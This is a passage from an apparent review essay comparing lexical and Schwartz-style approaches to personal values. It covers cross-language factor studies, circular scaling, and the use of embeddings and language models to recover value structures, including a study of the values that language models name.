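Personality questionnaires provide evidence that depends less on matching value words. Agreeable people put less weight on Status and comfort in the Netherlands, on Profit in Austria and on Social recognition in Spain. They also put less weight on power in Schwartz's questionnaire. The case for a common status factor is fairly good, because it would be surprising for agreeable people to score low on all four factors if they were unrelated.

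The evidence for a common religious factor is weak. Dutch Spirituality and Austrian Salvation sound similar, but emotionally stable people scored somewhat higher on Spirituality and lower on Salvation. Dutch Spirituality also overlaps with Spanish Idealism, which is about ideology and the wish for a better world. Spanish words for religion itself fell under Benevolence, along with generosity and politeness. In Northern Sotho, religion went with social concerns, and in English, "church" indicates Tradition. People in all these places differ in how much religion matters to them, but the values that accompany it vary from place to place. A researcher who gave everybody the same ready-made religion scale would have trouble finding this cultural difference.

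### What the shared words leave out

The German-Dutch comparison uses 168 shared words, about a quarter of the Dutch list and a third of the German one. A value that only one language has words for cannot appear in the joint structure. A value with ten words in Dutch and one in German may also be missing, because it will have at most a few shared words.

This loss defeats part of the lexical approach's purpose. The Estonian researchers objected to translating one questionnaire into many languages because this misses values specific to a culture. But a list of words that exist in both languages is very close to a translated questionnaire, though better sampled. The Chinese list includes *ren qing*, roughly the feelings and favours people owe one another, and even the English version of the study leaves the term untranslated. Any comparison with English would have to drop it or replace it with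 a term that loses some of its meaning.

A word and its translation may not mean the same thing. One of the Dutch factors was partly about aesthetics, and no component of the three-language structure emphasises it. The Spanish list contained both "beauty" and "aesthetics", but Spanish students rated these words much as they rated fame, popularity and elegance, so the words fell under Social recognition. The Spanish factor seems to concern being beautiful more than appreciating beauty.

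Wilkowski and colleagues, quoted by ZME Science, made a similar point about their English components. "Church" would be a bad indicator of tradition outside Christian cultures, and "fatness" a bad indicator of negativity prevention where people worry more about starving than about obesity. They still expected the underlying concepts to apply in large industrialised societies generally. On this view, researchers should look for factors that play the same role, even if the words differ. This is reasonable, but researchers then can't use the congruence coefficient, which needs the same words on both sides, and must rely more on their own judgement about which roles are the same.

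### What lies opposite a value

Languages might share a broad arrangement of values even if they divide it into different factors. Borg, Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches*, looked for Schwartz's circle in the Estonian word list. They used multidimensional scaling, which maps values so that those with similar ratings are close together, and unfolding, which also places people on the map, near the values they rate highly. Both methods produced the circle from the Estonian words as well as from Schwartz's questionnaire, and the factors from earlier studies fitted into it. The Estonian factors and Schwartz's circle may be two summaries of much the same ratings.

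The Spanish map only partly matches Schwartz's. After each student's ratings were standardised, justice and solidarity were opposite popularity and success, much as Schwartz places self-transcendence opposite self-enhancement. The other axis ran from competence and perseverance to love, tenderness and good mood. It somewhat resembles the Dutch opposition between duty and joy, but neither is the same as Schwartz's opposition between conservation and openness to change. Schwartz's scales were also in unexpected places on the map. Universalism was almost on top of security, and stimulation was next to power and achievement. Tradition and conformity, which should define one side of Schwartz's circle, had the weakest relation to the map.

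All these maps are limited by how their words were chosen. The Spanish researchers removed words with negative connotations at the second stage, and the other value lists also consist of things people consider good. Whatever lies opposite kindness on the map therefore has to be another good thing, such as success.

Wilkowski, Williamson and colleagues (2022), in *What is the "Opposite" of a Value?*, added the missing words for goals that most people find undesirable. These goals formed three groups of "vices", which they named Elitism, Rebellion and Disrepute. On maps of both desirable and undesirable goals, Elitism was opposite Inclusiveness, Rebellion opposite Tradition, and Disrepute opposite Prominence. Two further studies, with 280 undergraduates and 261 people online, repeated the test with Schwartz's own values. Universalism was opposite Elitism. Self-enhancement was opposite Disrepute,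 whereas Schwartz's circle places it opposite universalism and benevolence. This evidence suggests that people who want success are mainly trying to avoid being failures or disgraces, and do not necessarily care less about others.

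## Does the lexical approach add anything to Schwartz's theory?

In 2016, De Raad and colleagues published a comparison of Dutch, Austrian and Spanish values in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology* and presented the lexical approach as a way to fill gaps in Schwartz's theory. Schwartz responded in the same journal in 2017 that most of the gaps were not real and that the lexical components had gaps of their own. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues answered each of these points there that year, in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, and denied that lexical work is superfluous. They compared the two approaches especially by how well each covers the domain of values.

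### Do ten values cover everything?

De Raad and colleagues objected that theory-driven questionnaires leave out many value words. Schwartz agreed, but thought the omissions did no harm because his theory is not meant to be a taxonomy of words. In the theory, any value in any language has a place on the circle among values with similar motives. Speakers of different languages may name different points on the circle or make finer distinctions in some parts of it.

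On this view a missing word cannot count against the theory, which raises the question of what could. Any point on a flat map lies in some direction from the centre, so every new value will land nearer to one part of the circle than to the others. The claim that new values fit the circle therefore has content only if the theory can predict where they will land. A value that correlated about equally with all the others would be a problem for the theory, as would one that landed among values with different motives.

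Schwartz (1994) accepted a related test: if the ten values are comprehensive, cross-cultural studies should find no evidence of further types. *Exploring Associations Between the Self-Reported Values, Well-Being, and Health Behaviors* reports on a Finnish health survey that asked people to name their values in their own words. They gave 779,392 answers in 23,552 different terms, including misspellings, and even many of the common terms had no counterpart in Schwartz's questionnaire. The survey doesn't establish whether the missing terms form a further type of value, because the researchers sorted terms by meaning rather than by whether the same people tended to name them.

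De Raad and colleagues also thought that Schwartz's list overrepresents security. Schwartz was more surprised that security was missing from theirs. None of their components is named security, and neither are any of the facets, the narrower groups of words within a component. The only word that refers to security directly is 43rd on the list for the competence component. Yet people who feel even moderately threatened put safety ahead of other concerns, and right-wing politicians often appeal to it.

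This is a good criticism, and lexical researchers can only partly answer it by explaining how their method works. A language may have too few words for security to produce a factor, or people in safe countries may want security about equally, so their ratings hardly differ. Even the Swiss officers' ratings produced no security factor, although security is central to an army's work, but their list had only one word for it. Either explanation would account for the missing factor, but neither makes security less important. A theorist who starts from what people need to survive is unlikely to overlook it.

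### The case of aesthetics

De Raad and colleagues gave aesthetics as their example of a value that Schwartz's list underrepresents. Schwartz's questionnaire has one item for it, "a world of beauty", which counts towards universalism along with items such as equality and protecting the environment. Someone who loves art and cares nothing for equality would get a middling universalism score that describes neither attitude.

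Schwartz conceded that the list otherwise lacks aesthetic values but doubted that this was a loss. Researchers in 20 countries had been free to add missing values to the questionnaire before using it, and none mentioned aesthetics. Among the lexical studies, only the Dutch one had found a factor that was even partly about aesthetics. In the three-language analysis, "aesthetics" belonged to a facet of the status component called comfort, along with "consumption" and "sexuality". Schwartz concluded that few people are strongly motivated by the pursuit of beauty.

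The argument from the 20 countries is weak because the researchers had a list that already included "a world of beauty", so they had little reason to add anything similar. The lexical results are better evidence, but they don't show that aesthetics is unimportant, since a value may matter a lot to some people without having enough words to form a factor.

Beauty's place on the circle is also unclear. Schwartz put it under universalism. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, a study of a Dutch internet panel, found that it fitted best under stimulation, with "an exciting life". In the three-language analysis, it was grouped with comfort and status, and status belongs to power, on the opposite side of the circle from universalism.

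Part of the explanation may be that "a world of beauty" makes people think of landscapes and museums, while "aesthetics" makes them think of clothes and furniture. That would not explain the result from the Dutch panel, because Schwartz took his item from Rokeach's survey. However, Rokeach's list has no items about protecting nature, which might have moved beauty closer to universalism. Beauty therefore fits in the circle, as Schwartz's theory requires, but its position seems to depend on the wording and on the other values listed.

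### The word lists behind the theory

Schwartz's list depends partly on the dictionary. Before Schwartz, the best-known questionnaire was Rokeach's, with 18 terminal values and 18 instrumental ones. Rokeach took the instrumental values from a list of 555 trait words by the psychologist Norman Anderson, who had taken them from Allport and Odbert's list. Words such as "honest" and "ambitious" therefore came into values research from Webster's dictionary. Rokeach gathered the terminal values by reading the literature, asking graduate students and interviewing about a hundred adults in Lansing, Michigan.

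Schwartz then used 21 of Rokeach's 36 items in his questionnaire and added others. His theory contributed an account of which items belong together and why, whereas Rokeach had offered a list.

Researchers can test that account with Rokeach's items, because he chose them before the theory existed. In the Dutch panel, the items formed a circle with all the values in the expected order, although "pleasure" fell in the self-direction region and "national security" alone accounted for 17 percent of the misfit between the map and the data. But the test was lenient, because the researchers used only some of the items and assigned them to values partly according to fit. They assigned "freedom", for example, to universalism, although it counts towards self-direction in Schwartz's questionnaire. The circle that Borg and colleagues found in ratings of Estonian value words is better evidence, because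 nobody had picked those words with Schwartz's theory in mind.

### How the same data can give factors and a circle

The Estonian ratings had earlier yielded six factors. Both results can be correct, because factor analysis identifies separate groups of words, while Schwartz's method, multidimensional scaling, places similar values near each other whether or not there are gaps between groups.

Suppose that eight values, A to H, are spaced evenly around a circle, 45 degrees apart, and that the correlation between any two is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours then correlate 0.71, values two places apart 0, values three places apart -0.71, and opposites -1. Principal component analysis finds two components with eigenvalues of 4 each, which together account for all the variance. The researcher still has to decide where to put the axes. Here are two of the possible solutions:

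| Value | Solution 1, first factor | Solution 1, second factor | Solution 2, first factor | Solution 2, second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | -0.38 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.92 | -0.38 | 0.92 |
| D | -0.38 | 0.92 | -0.92 | 0.38 |
| E | -0.92 | 0.38 | -0.92 | -0.38 |
| F | -0.92 | -0.38 | -0.38 | -0.92 |
| G | -0.38 | -0.92 | 0.38 | -0.92 |
| H | 0.38 | -0.92 | 0.92 | -0.38 |

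In the first solution A belongs with B, and in the second it belongs with H. Both solutions look acceptable, with high loadings on one factor and low loadings on the other. Varimax gives no reason to prefer either, because in this example every position of the axes gets the same varimax score. With real data, the result would depend on small irregularities, such as a few extra synonyms for B. The researcher would then report a boundary that reflects the word list more than the people who rated it.

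Scaling can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting a circle where there is none. Three unrelated groups of values will form a triangle on the map, and a circle can be drawn through the corners of any triangle. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) objects that scaling is biased towards showing circles. Centring the ratings strengthens the effect. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) showed that centred ratings give rounder maps than raw ones, with lower stress, the usual measure of how badly the distances on a map fit the data.

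A ring on a map is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger if the values appear in a predicted order and their correlations fall steadily with distance around the ring.

The Dutch and Spanish maps differed from Schwartz's in the order of the values. Schwartz suggested that methods and word lists might explain this, and added that values may lie on a sphere, which would look different from different angles. A sphere could explain why neighbouring values change places, but it cannot easily explain a missing opposition. Two points on opposite sides of a sphere appear on opposite sides of the centre from every angle except straight along the line between them, when both appear at the centre. Tradition and conformity did have the weakest relation to the Spanish map, which would fit such an angle. But stimulation, their opposite in Schwartz's theory, should then have had a weak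 relation too, and it instead appeared beside power and achievement.

Schwartz prefers the circle partly for its simplicity. *Functional theories of human values*, Schwartz's comment on a rival theory by Valdiney Gouveia and colleagues, makes a similar case for the continuum of motives. Describing 139 words with five components takes 695 loadings, while a perfect circle requires only one angle per word.

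In practice, Schwartz also has to divide the circle, because researchers must turn the continuum into scores before they can use it to predict votes or attitudes. They have had trouble separating even the ten values. *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?* (Knoppen and Saris, 2009) discusses studies led by Eldad Davidov in which only hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and security could be kept separate. The other six had to be merged in neighbouring pairs, such as power with achievement. Knoppen and Saris questioned whether merging them was meaningful and proposed an alternative.

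In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis to support dividing the circle into 19 values, so Schwartz does not treat every boundary as a mere convenience. That makes merging neighbouring values harder to accept than it would be if the boundaries were arbitrary. Schwartz and lexical researchers are closer here than their talk of circles and factors suggests, because both divide up the domain and use statistics to defend the divisions.

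### Factors that mix several motives

Schwartz complained that the lexical components are hard to interpret because each combines different values. One component has facets for benevolence, awareness, dedication and virtue, which in Schwartz's terms cover universalism, benevolence, tradition and conformity. Every facet also loads to some extent on the other four components.

Schwartz blamed this partly on principal component analysis. Factor analysis assumes that the words in a factor reflect one underlying variable, as several thermometers register the same temperature. A component is only a weighted sum, and the words in it may be as different as income and schooling in an index of social class. This distinction probably matters little here. In the earlier example with honesty, kindness, wealth and status, the two techniques gave loadings of different sizes but the same groups. Facets that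 load on several components would be a problem with either technique.

Schwartz argued that the Big Five show the lexical approach can do better, because each factor has six coherent facets that load almost entirely on it. This overstates how coherent the Big Five are. The six facets per factor come from a questionnaire whose designers wrote items for each facet, and ratings of dictionary words rarely produce such a clean structure. Saucier (2022), a lexical researcher, calls the broad personality factors "collages" of finer components in *Intimations of a New Paradigm for Lexical Studies in Psychology*, and notes that their composition varies between measures and between languages. Rejecting factors because their content is mixed would therefore mean rejecting the best-known factors in personality psychology too.

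Schwartz also used the mixtures as evidence for the circle. Universalism, benevolence, tradition and conformity are neighbours on it, and all help people maintain good relations with others. When De Raad and colleagues extracted seven components, Schwartz judged six of them to be close to power, benevolence, tradition, achievement, self-direction and stimulation. Achievement, self-direction and stimulation had split off from one broader component, and benevolence and tradition from another. This is roughly what the circle predicts, although Schwartz matched the components to the values after seeing the results, and hedonism, which the circle places between stimulation and achievement, was not among the six.

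If Schwartz is right about this, the component that runs from universalism to conformity is a long stretch of his circle rather than a blur or a new value. It crosses the border between self-transcendence and conservation, two of his four higher-order groups. It might still be interesting that speakers of three languages group together values that Schwartz separates. But a broad score can hide the part that matters. A single score for self-direction, for example, would have hidden that openness to experience is associated only with independence of thought.

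### What is distinctive about a culture

De Raad and colleagues described Schwartz's theory as a fixed framework that cannot capture what is specific to a culture. Schwartz replied that they were confusing the theory with the choice of items and boundaries. The theory sets no limit on which values a culture may have, and only requires that they form a circle.

This is a better defense of the theory than of the questionnaire. A culture may have a value that would fit between tradition and benevolence, but a researcher using a fixed list of items will miss it. Finding it requires collecting the local words first, as lexical researchers do.

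Lexical researchers lose much of this advantage when they compare languages, as Schwartz pointed out, because they must drop the words that the languages do not share. Even the five components from the broader analysis represent local values unevenly. A single component accounted for at least half the variance in ten of the 15 values specific to one of the three countries, but not in the other five. That is arguably not bad for such a coarse summary, but Schwartz expected the local values to become still harder to recognise as researchers added languages.

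Schwartz then checked whether the lexical results rank the three countries as other research does. To compare the countries, De Raad and colleagues had used 139 shared words, which gave components for self-direction, virtue, pleasure, spirituality, and pride and reputation. The rankings on pleasure and virtue each perfectly matched the ranking on one of Schwartz's own cultural dimensions. The other three components were unrelated or negatively related to similar dimensions. Schwartz concluded that pleasure and virtue were the more trustworthy components, and worried that neither emerged as a distinct component in the broader analysis.

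These comparisons show almost nothing. Three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings will match perfectly one time in six. Schwartz made eight comparisons and found two perfect matches, when chance alone would produce one or two. De Raad and colleagues had hesitated to make such comparisons because the dimensions have different emphases. The small number of countries was another good reason to hesitate.

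Applied to more countries, Schwartz's approach can also reveal cultural differences in the shape of the circle itself. Strack and Dobewall, in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, analysed 98 samples from 33 countries and found that the circle is closer to an ellipse in the less developed countries, which means that some oppositions are stronger than others. Researchers can discover this only by using the same items in every country, so a study of one country's vocabulary cannot reveal it.

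### Whether the extra values predict anything

The exchange clarified that a word missing from Schwartz's questionnaire does not refute his circular model of values. Lexical factors do not refute it either, since values arranged in a circle can also produce factors. Schwartz ended with a challenge that is easier to test. He asked lexical researchers to show that their components preserve what is specific to each culture and predict and explain what people think and do better than existing value scales.

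Some evidence suggests that culture-specific factors measure something real. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, by Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, including Schwartz, correlated people's ratings of their own values with other people's ratings of them. The median correlation was 0.50 for six culture-specific factors and 0.47 for Schwartz's four higher-order groups, so other people can evidently judge both about equally well. The culture-specific factors may still add nothing to Schwartz's groups, because both sets of scores could reflect the same differences between people.

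A researcher could test whether the lexical factors add anything by predicting some behaviour from Schwartz's values alone, then adding the factors and measuring how much the prediction improves. Equilibrium, the Spanish factor for calm and good sense, is a promising candidate because Schwartz's values did not predict it very well. If including it improved predictions of how people cope with losing a job, for example, the lexical approach would have added something useful to the theory. If it made no difference, Schwartz could reasonably say that the Spanish researchers had found more words for values without explaining any more behaviour.

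## Can a value structure be recovered from text alone?

People who rate "honesty" highly will usually rate "sincerity" highly too. Suppose that people who rate "wealth" highly also tend to rate "status" highly. Factor analysis treats these two correlations alike, but they probably have different causes. Honesty and sincerity mean almost the same thing, so anyone who answers consistently will rate them alike. Wealth and status mean different things, and a person could want one without the other, so if the same people usually want both, we have learned something about what people value.

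Value words can correlate in people's ratings because they have similar meanings or because people who endorse one tend to endorse the other. Most pairs involve some of both, and the ratings alone do not separate the two causes. Researchers can estimate how much meaning contributes by deriving factors from judgements of meaning or a computer analysis of text instead. If these factors match those from the ratings, similarity in meaning may explain them without a theory of human motives.

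Similarity in meaning may explain why a person rates honesty and sincerity alike, but it cannot explain why that person gives both a 5 while another gives both a 2.

In the 1970s, Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder raised this worry about personality research, arguing that ratings of people largely reflect the raters' ideas about which words belong together rather than the people being rated.

### Asking people what values mean

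In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked 1,086 people in the UK and Brazil how similar values are in meaning, without asking how important they are. They turned the answers into maps and measured how well each map fitted Schwartz's circle by rotating, flipping and rescaling one to bring it as close as possible to the other. A fit of 1 would be perfect.

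| Task | Participants | Fit to Schwartz's circle |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the similarity of 16 values, pair by pair | 109 | 0.86 |
| Rate the similarity of Schwartz's ten values, with definitions | 111 (UK), 69 (Brazil) | 0.89, 0.92 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten | 156 | 0.80 |
| Compare the 57 with the four higher-order groups | 107 | 0.68 |
| Place the 57 on Schwartz's two dimensions | 167 (UK), 86 (Brazil) | 0.73, 0.72 |
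| Sort the 57 into piles | 129 | 0.49 |
| Arrange the 57 on a screen | 152 | 0.71 |

Four of the seven tasks used Schwartz's own categories, and in one of these participants first read a summary of the theory. Good fits on these four tasks mainly show that people understand the categories. The other three tasks are better tests, and their results vary more. The fit of 0.86 comes from 16 values the researchers picked to be well spaced around the circle. With all 57 values, people who arranged them on a screen produced something like the circle, while people who sorted them into piles mostly separated social values from personal ones. Coelho and colleagues suggest that this happened because some people make only a few large piles.

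The people who arranged values on a screen also rated how important each value was to them. The map of meanings and the map of importance ratings matched fairly well, with a fit of 0.74. An earlier study by Pakizeh and colleagues found a much weaker link. Pairs of values that people judged similar in meaning differed only slightly less in importance than other pairs (r = -0.26). The maps may explain part of this gap, because they average over many people and keep only two dimensions, which removes much of the detail on which meaning and importance differ.

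Coelho and colleagues think that motives are still needed as an explanation in addition to meaning. They argue that universalism and benevolence both predict altruism, which similarity of concepts alone would not explain. But if benevolence predicts altruism, any near-synonym of benevolence will predict it too. Two values that the same people hold but that people consider quite different in meaning would be more convincing evidence of shared motives.

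### Asking a language model to fill in blanks

Cutler and Condon's "deep lexical hypothesis" study replaced the participants with DeBERTa, a language model that Microsoft trained to fill in missing words. For each of 435 trait adjectives, they gave the model the sentence "Those close to me say I have a [blank] [blank] and [adjective] personality." The model is likely to fill the blanks with different words if the adjective is "condescending" than if it is "generous".

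The researchers used the numbers that the model calculates before choosing words for the blanks, rather than the words themselves. Each blank has 1,024 such numbers, and averaging the two blanks gave every adjective a column of 1,024. They then correlated the columns as if 1,024 people had rated the adjectives, extracted components, and compared these with the components of real ratings from an earlier study, in which people had described themselves or someone they knew.

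For 75 percent of the 94,395 pairs of adjectives, the two correlations had the same sign. The model's correlations were much stronger, averaging 0.25 (ignoring the sign) compared with 0.09 in the ratings. Agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, three of the Big Five, appeared in the model's data. Their congruences with the human factors were 0.79 to 0.85, at or just below the usual threshold for fair similarity. Neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability) and openness did not emerge as separate factors. Before rotation, one component mixed words from both, such as "emotional" and "philosophical".

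Seven of eight versions of the sentence gave much the same first three components. Results varied more across the 18 models. One trained on tweets did moderately well, one trained on health records did poorly, and one built to detect toxic comments recovered only one component. None of the 18 recovered neuroticism or openness.

Cutler and Condon conclude that the shared structure in people's ratings is mostly semantic, and that the case for counting neuroticism and openness among the most basic dimensions is weaker than it seemed. Another possible explanation is that anxiety, moodiness and irritability go together in people more than the words for them do in texts. In that case, ratings would reflect a real trait that the model does not detect.

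### Predicting a questionnaire from its wording

Newer studies use sentence embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model calculates for a sentence, and training makes the lists similar for sentences with similar meanings. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, and they can factor-analyze the resulting table of similarities like a table of correlations.

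*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses the 57 items of a questionnaire for Schwartz's 19 narrower values. One item reads "It is important to him/her to have a good time."

Embeddings have trouble with opposites because two sentences on the same topic get similar numbers even if they contradict each other. In an example from Hommel and Arslan, a widely used model gave "I am the life of the party" a similarity of 0.35 with "I keep in the background" and only 0.32 with "I make friends easily". Schwartz's circle needs negative correlations, so Pellert and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each item. This works like centring people's ratings, with each position in the embedding treated as a person. Because centring itself tends to create opposites, the evidence is in which values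 end up opposite each other. Universalism was roughly opposite power, and self-direction was far from conformity, as Schwartz's theory predicts.

With the best of five models, embedding similarities for the 171 pairs of values correlated 0.74 with the correlations in data from 49 countries, so wording accounted for 55 percent of the variance. The rest might reflect real differences between meaning and motivation, careless answers, or biases in the model's training text.

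The embeddings also gave an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.77 for the 19 values, compared with 0.70 for people's responses. Three sentences that express the same idea can therefore produce a high alpha without any respondents.

Schwartz and colleagues wrote the items in this questionnaire to express the theory, so finding Schwartz's circle in their wording is less surprising than it may sound. The questionnaire is also online and may have been in the models' training data, although Pellert and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. A list of words taken from a dictionary would be a harder test.

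Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, applied a similar method to 50 statements that measure the Big Five and compared the result with answers from 874,434 people. Pairs of statements with similar meanings tended to get similar answers, but the correlation was only 0.46. Openness matched best, with a congruence of 0.92, and agreeableness matched worst, with 0.52. Two factors mixed agreeableness with extraversion, perhaps because statements about both describe warmth and sociability.

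This is nearly the opposite of what Cutler and Condon found with adjectives, where agreeableness was clear and openness was not. The openness statements in this questionnaire are easy to group by topic because they are mostly about ideas, imagination and vocabulary, which the other statements hardly mention. A trait's absence from one analysis of text is poor evidence that language lacks it, because the result depends heavily on how the researchers worded the trait.

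The result also depends on the model. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) tested 12 models that read two items together and score their similarity. For eight of them, the scores significantly predicted how strongly the answers to two personality questionnaires correlated.

Some disagreements between wording and answers are more informative than the average correlation. Yanitski and Westbury describe Kojima and colleagues' study of 145 psychiatric symptoms, in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the embeddings. These symptoms occur together in people, possibly for bodily reasons, but their descriptions have little in common, so an analysis of meaning alone would not have found this factor.

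Both analyses in that study also produced a general factor on which every symptom loaded, and the two factors had a congruence of 0.97. That figure is less impressive because uniformly positive loadings inflate congruence. The two factors may also have different causes. Embeddings give all sentences some similarity, while people may differ in how readily they report any symptom.

In Feraco and Toffalini's study of a character-strengths questionnaire, the wording of the items was more useful for confirming a structure than for ruling one out. They tested various groupings of the items against embeddings of their wording and against the answers of 31,697 people. Every grouping that fitted the embeddings also fitted the answers, but so did about half of the groupings that did not fit the embeddings.

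### Measuring values from what people write

The studies above compare words with each other. Researchers can also get evidence about particular people's values from text by comparing how often different authors use value words.

Bardi, Calogero and Mullen (2008), in *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations*, chose three nouns for each of Schwartz's ten values, such as "respect", "tradition" and "custom" for tradition. They wanted each noun to appear often on the same web pages as the other nouns for its value, and less often with nouns for other values. Their measure divides the number of pages that contain both words by the average number that contain each. If "kindness" were on 10 million pages, "mercy" on 6 million and both on 2 million, the score would be 2/8, or 0.25.

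Two findings supported the validity of the word list. The relations between its ten sets of words resembled the structure of values found in questionnaires. The frequency of the words in American newspapers from 1900 to 2000 also followed records of behaviour that matched the values they expressed more closely than records of other behaviour. Because the newspaper analysis compares years rather than people, it may show that the country was preoccupied with power at some time, but not that the journalists who wrote about power wanted it.

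In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 people to write in their own words, for at least six minutes each, about their most important values and about everything they had done in the past week. Words that often occurred in the same essays formed 16 value themes, including religious faith, empathy, work and honesty, and 27 themes of behaviour. The participants also completed Schwartz's questionnaire. Their scores were related to the value themes in sensible ways, but weakly. Where there was a link, it typically accounted for 1 to 4 percent of the variance.

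The value themes predicted the themes of behaviour better than Schwartz's questionnaire did, which is close to what Schwartz later asked of lexical researchers. But the comparison favours the value themes, because both sets of themes came from essays by the same people. Someone who writes about God in one essay is likely to mention church in the other, partly because of how they write. Some themes also came from the instructions, which asked about "central" values, "guiding principles" and "difficult decisions". Two of the 16 themes consist largely of these words, and a researcher who hadn't seen the instructions might have mistaken them for things people value.

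The largest of these projects is *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, by Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues. Experts assigned 2,570 words to Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers kept the 1,068 that tended to occur with other words for the same value in at least two collections of text. The texts were novels, blogs, essays and Facebook updates by 182,197 authors.

They checked the dictionary against several things:

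- Schwartz's circle, which the word counts reproduced roughly, with both main oppositions in place but some groups closer together than in surveys
- existing dictionaries for related topics, such as religion and family
- the authors' age, gender and political orientation
- the authors' own answers to Schwartz's questionnaire

The last and most direct check compared word counts with questionnaire answers, which were available for only about 2,100 of the authors. For seven of the ten values, the two measures correlated between 0.1 and 0.4, so they shared between 1 and 16 percent of their variance. Correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 are typical for measures of this kind. They may be useful for comparing large groups but are far too low for judging an individual.

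Yet the words for each value were very consistent with each other, with an average reliability of 0.94. The dictionary counts both "danger" and "safe" as references to security, on the assumption that people write more about what matters to them. This is often true, but a text about a war will contain many words about danger and safety whatever its author cares about most, and a thriller writer may mention danger only because the plot needs it.

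### When a language model assigns the scores

A language model is an attractive replacement for a dictionary because it can judge a whole sentence, so it need not treat every mention of danger as a wish for security. But a model that scores a text for many values may add correlations that are not in the text. If it has learned that honesty and integrity are similar, it may give a text high scores for both when there is evidence for only one. Over many texts, the two would form a factor even if the writers did not value them together.

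Some evidence suggests that models do exaggerate such connections. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), language models inferred people's psychological traits. The pattern of correlations was very similar to the human one, but in one analysis the correlations were about 1.4 times as strong. The models exaggerated them more than a simple method based on similarity of meaning did. Such exaggeration would make any scale look more reliable than it is. For a five-word scale with an average correlation of 0.3, Cronbach's alpha is 0.68. Multiplying the correlation by 1.4 raises alpha to 0.78, even though the respondents are no more consistent.

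Models also differ in the connections they have learned. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) had three models act out the same combinations of personality traits and compared the correlations in their answers with human data. The match was 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.06 for a small Llama model, compared with 0.56 between two sets of human data. A factor structure that depends on one model's scores might therefore change if another model were used.

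Language models can learn which attitudes tend to occur in the same person, as well as what words mean, because they learn from texts in which people describe each other and argue for their opinions. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) had GPT-4o estimate how strongly pairs of attitudes correlate. Its estimates leaned towards pairs with similar meanings, but they still correlated 0.72 with the human results when the statements had little meaning in common.

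Wording also doesn't explain all the differences when language models are the respondents. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47 percent of the variance in their scores. In their analysis, the items' wording explained only 7 percent of the variation in how strongly the items were related to that component.

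A study that uses a model to score text can test whether its factors only reflect similarity in word meaning by factoring the embeddings of the value words. If this gives the same factors, the scores add little evidence about how the respondents differ. The most informative pairs of value words are those whose scores correlate despite their different meanings, especially if several scoring models produce the same correlation.

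## What values do language models name when asked?

In *Beyond Human Norms* (2024), Biedma, Yi and colleagues asked roughly thirty language models to name their values and sorted the answers into three dimensions. They present their method, ValueLex, as the first attempt to derive a value system from what models produce. The models are now several generations old, so the results for particular ones are mostly of historical interest, but later researchers have either reused the three dimensions or contrasted their own work with them.

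Biedma and colleagues doubted that human value systems suit language models. They open with an example in which a model's response rejects sanctity as a value and names accuracy, objectivity and respect instead. They assumed that the lexical hypothesis holds for models because models learn from text in which people have already put values into words.

### From 32 models to 197 words

Of the 32 models, seven were pretrained and two were instruction-tuned. Biedma and colleagues class the other 23 as aligned, which usually means that developers had also trained them on human preferences. They ran the models at various sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, and counted each combination of model and setting as a separate respondent. There were 525 respondents. The procedure had five steps:

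1. Each respondent answered 15 differently worded requests for its values, several times each.
2. Fixed rules and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, picked the value words out of the answers. This yielded 43,884 words but only 197 different value terms.
3. A factor analysis looked for terms that tended to occur together, and its eigenvalues determined the number of dimensions.
4. A clustering program called k-means regrouped the terms by meaning, using their embeddings. It assigns each word to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.
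5. GPT-4 named the groups, so that the researchers' own preferences would not influence the names.

| Dimension | Subdimension | Example words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-competent | accuracy, knowledge, completeness, improvement |
| Competence | User-oriented | helpful, factual, informative, cooperativeness |
| Character | Social | friendliness, empathetic |
| Character | Idealistic | altruism, environmentalism, patriotism, freedom |
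| Integrity | Professional | confidentiality, explainability, accessibility |
| Integrity | Ethical | justice, unbiased |

Some of the borders look arbitrary. "Accuracy" and "factual" mean nearly the same thing, yet they fall into different subdimensions.

Much of this value system resembles those found in human languages, although Biedma and colleagues call it non-human. Competence was already a factor in Dutch and Spanish, and the Social words would fit under benevolence in most of the languages studied. The Idealistic group resembles Idealism, the least stable of the Spanish factors, which also combined altruism, ecology and nationalism. The models' system differs mainly in that none of its three dimensions is about status, family, religion or pleasure.

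Biedma and colleagues also report that the three dimensions do not conflict, whereas achievement and benevolence can conflict in humans. They suggest that models may lack the personal motives that cause such conflicts. A simpler explanation is that listing values does not require choosing between them. A person can also write "ambition" next to "kindness", and in human ratings, too, opposition between values appears mainly after researchers centre the data.

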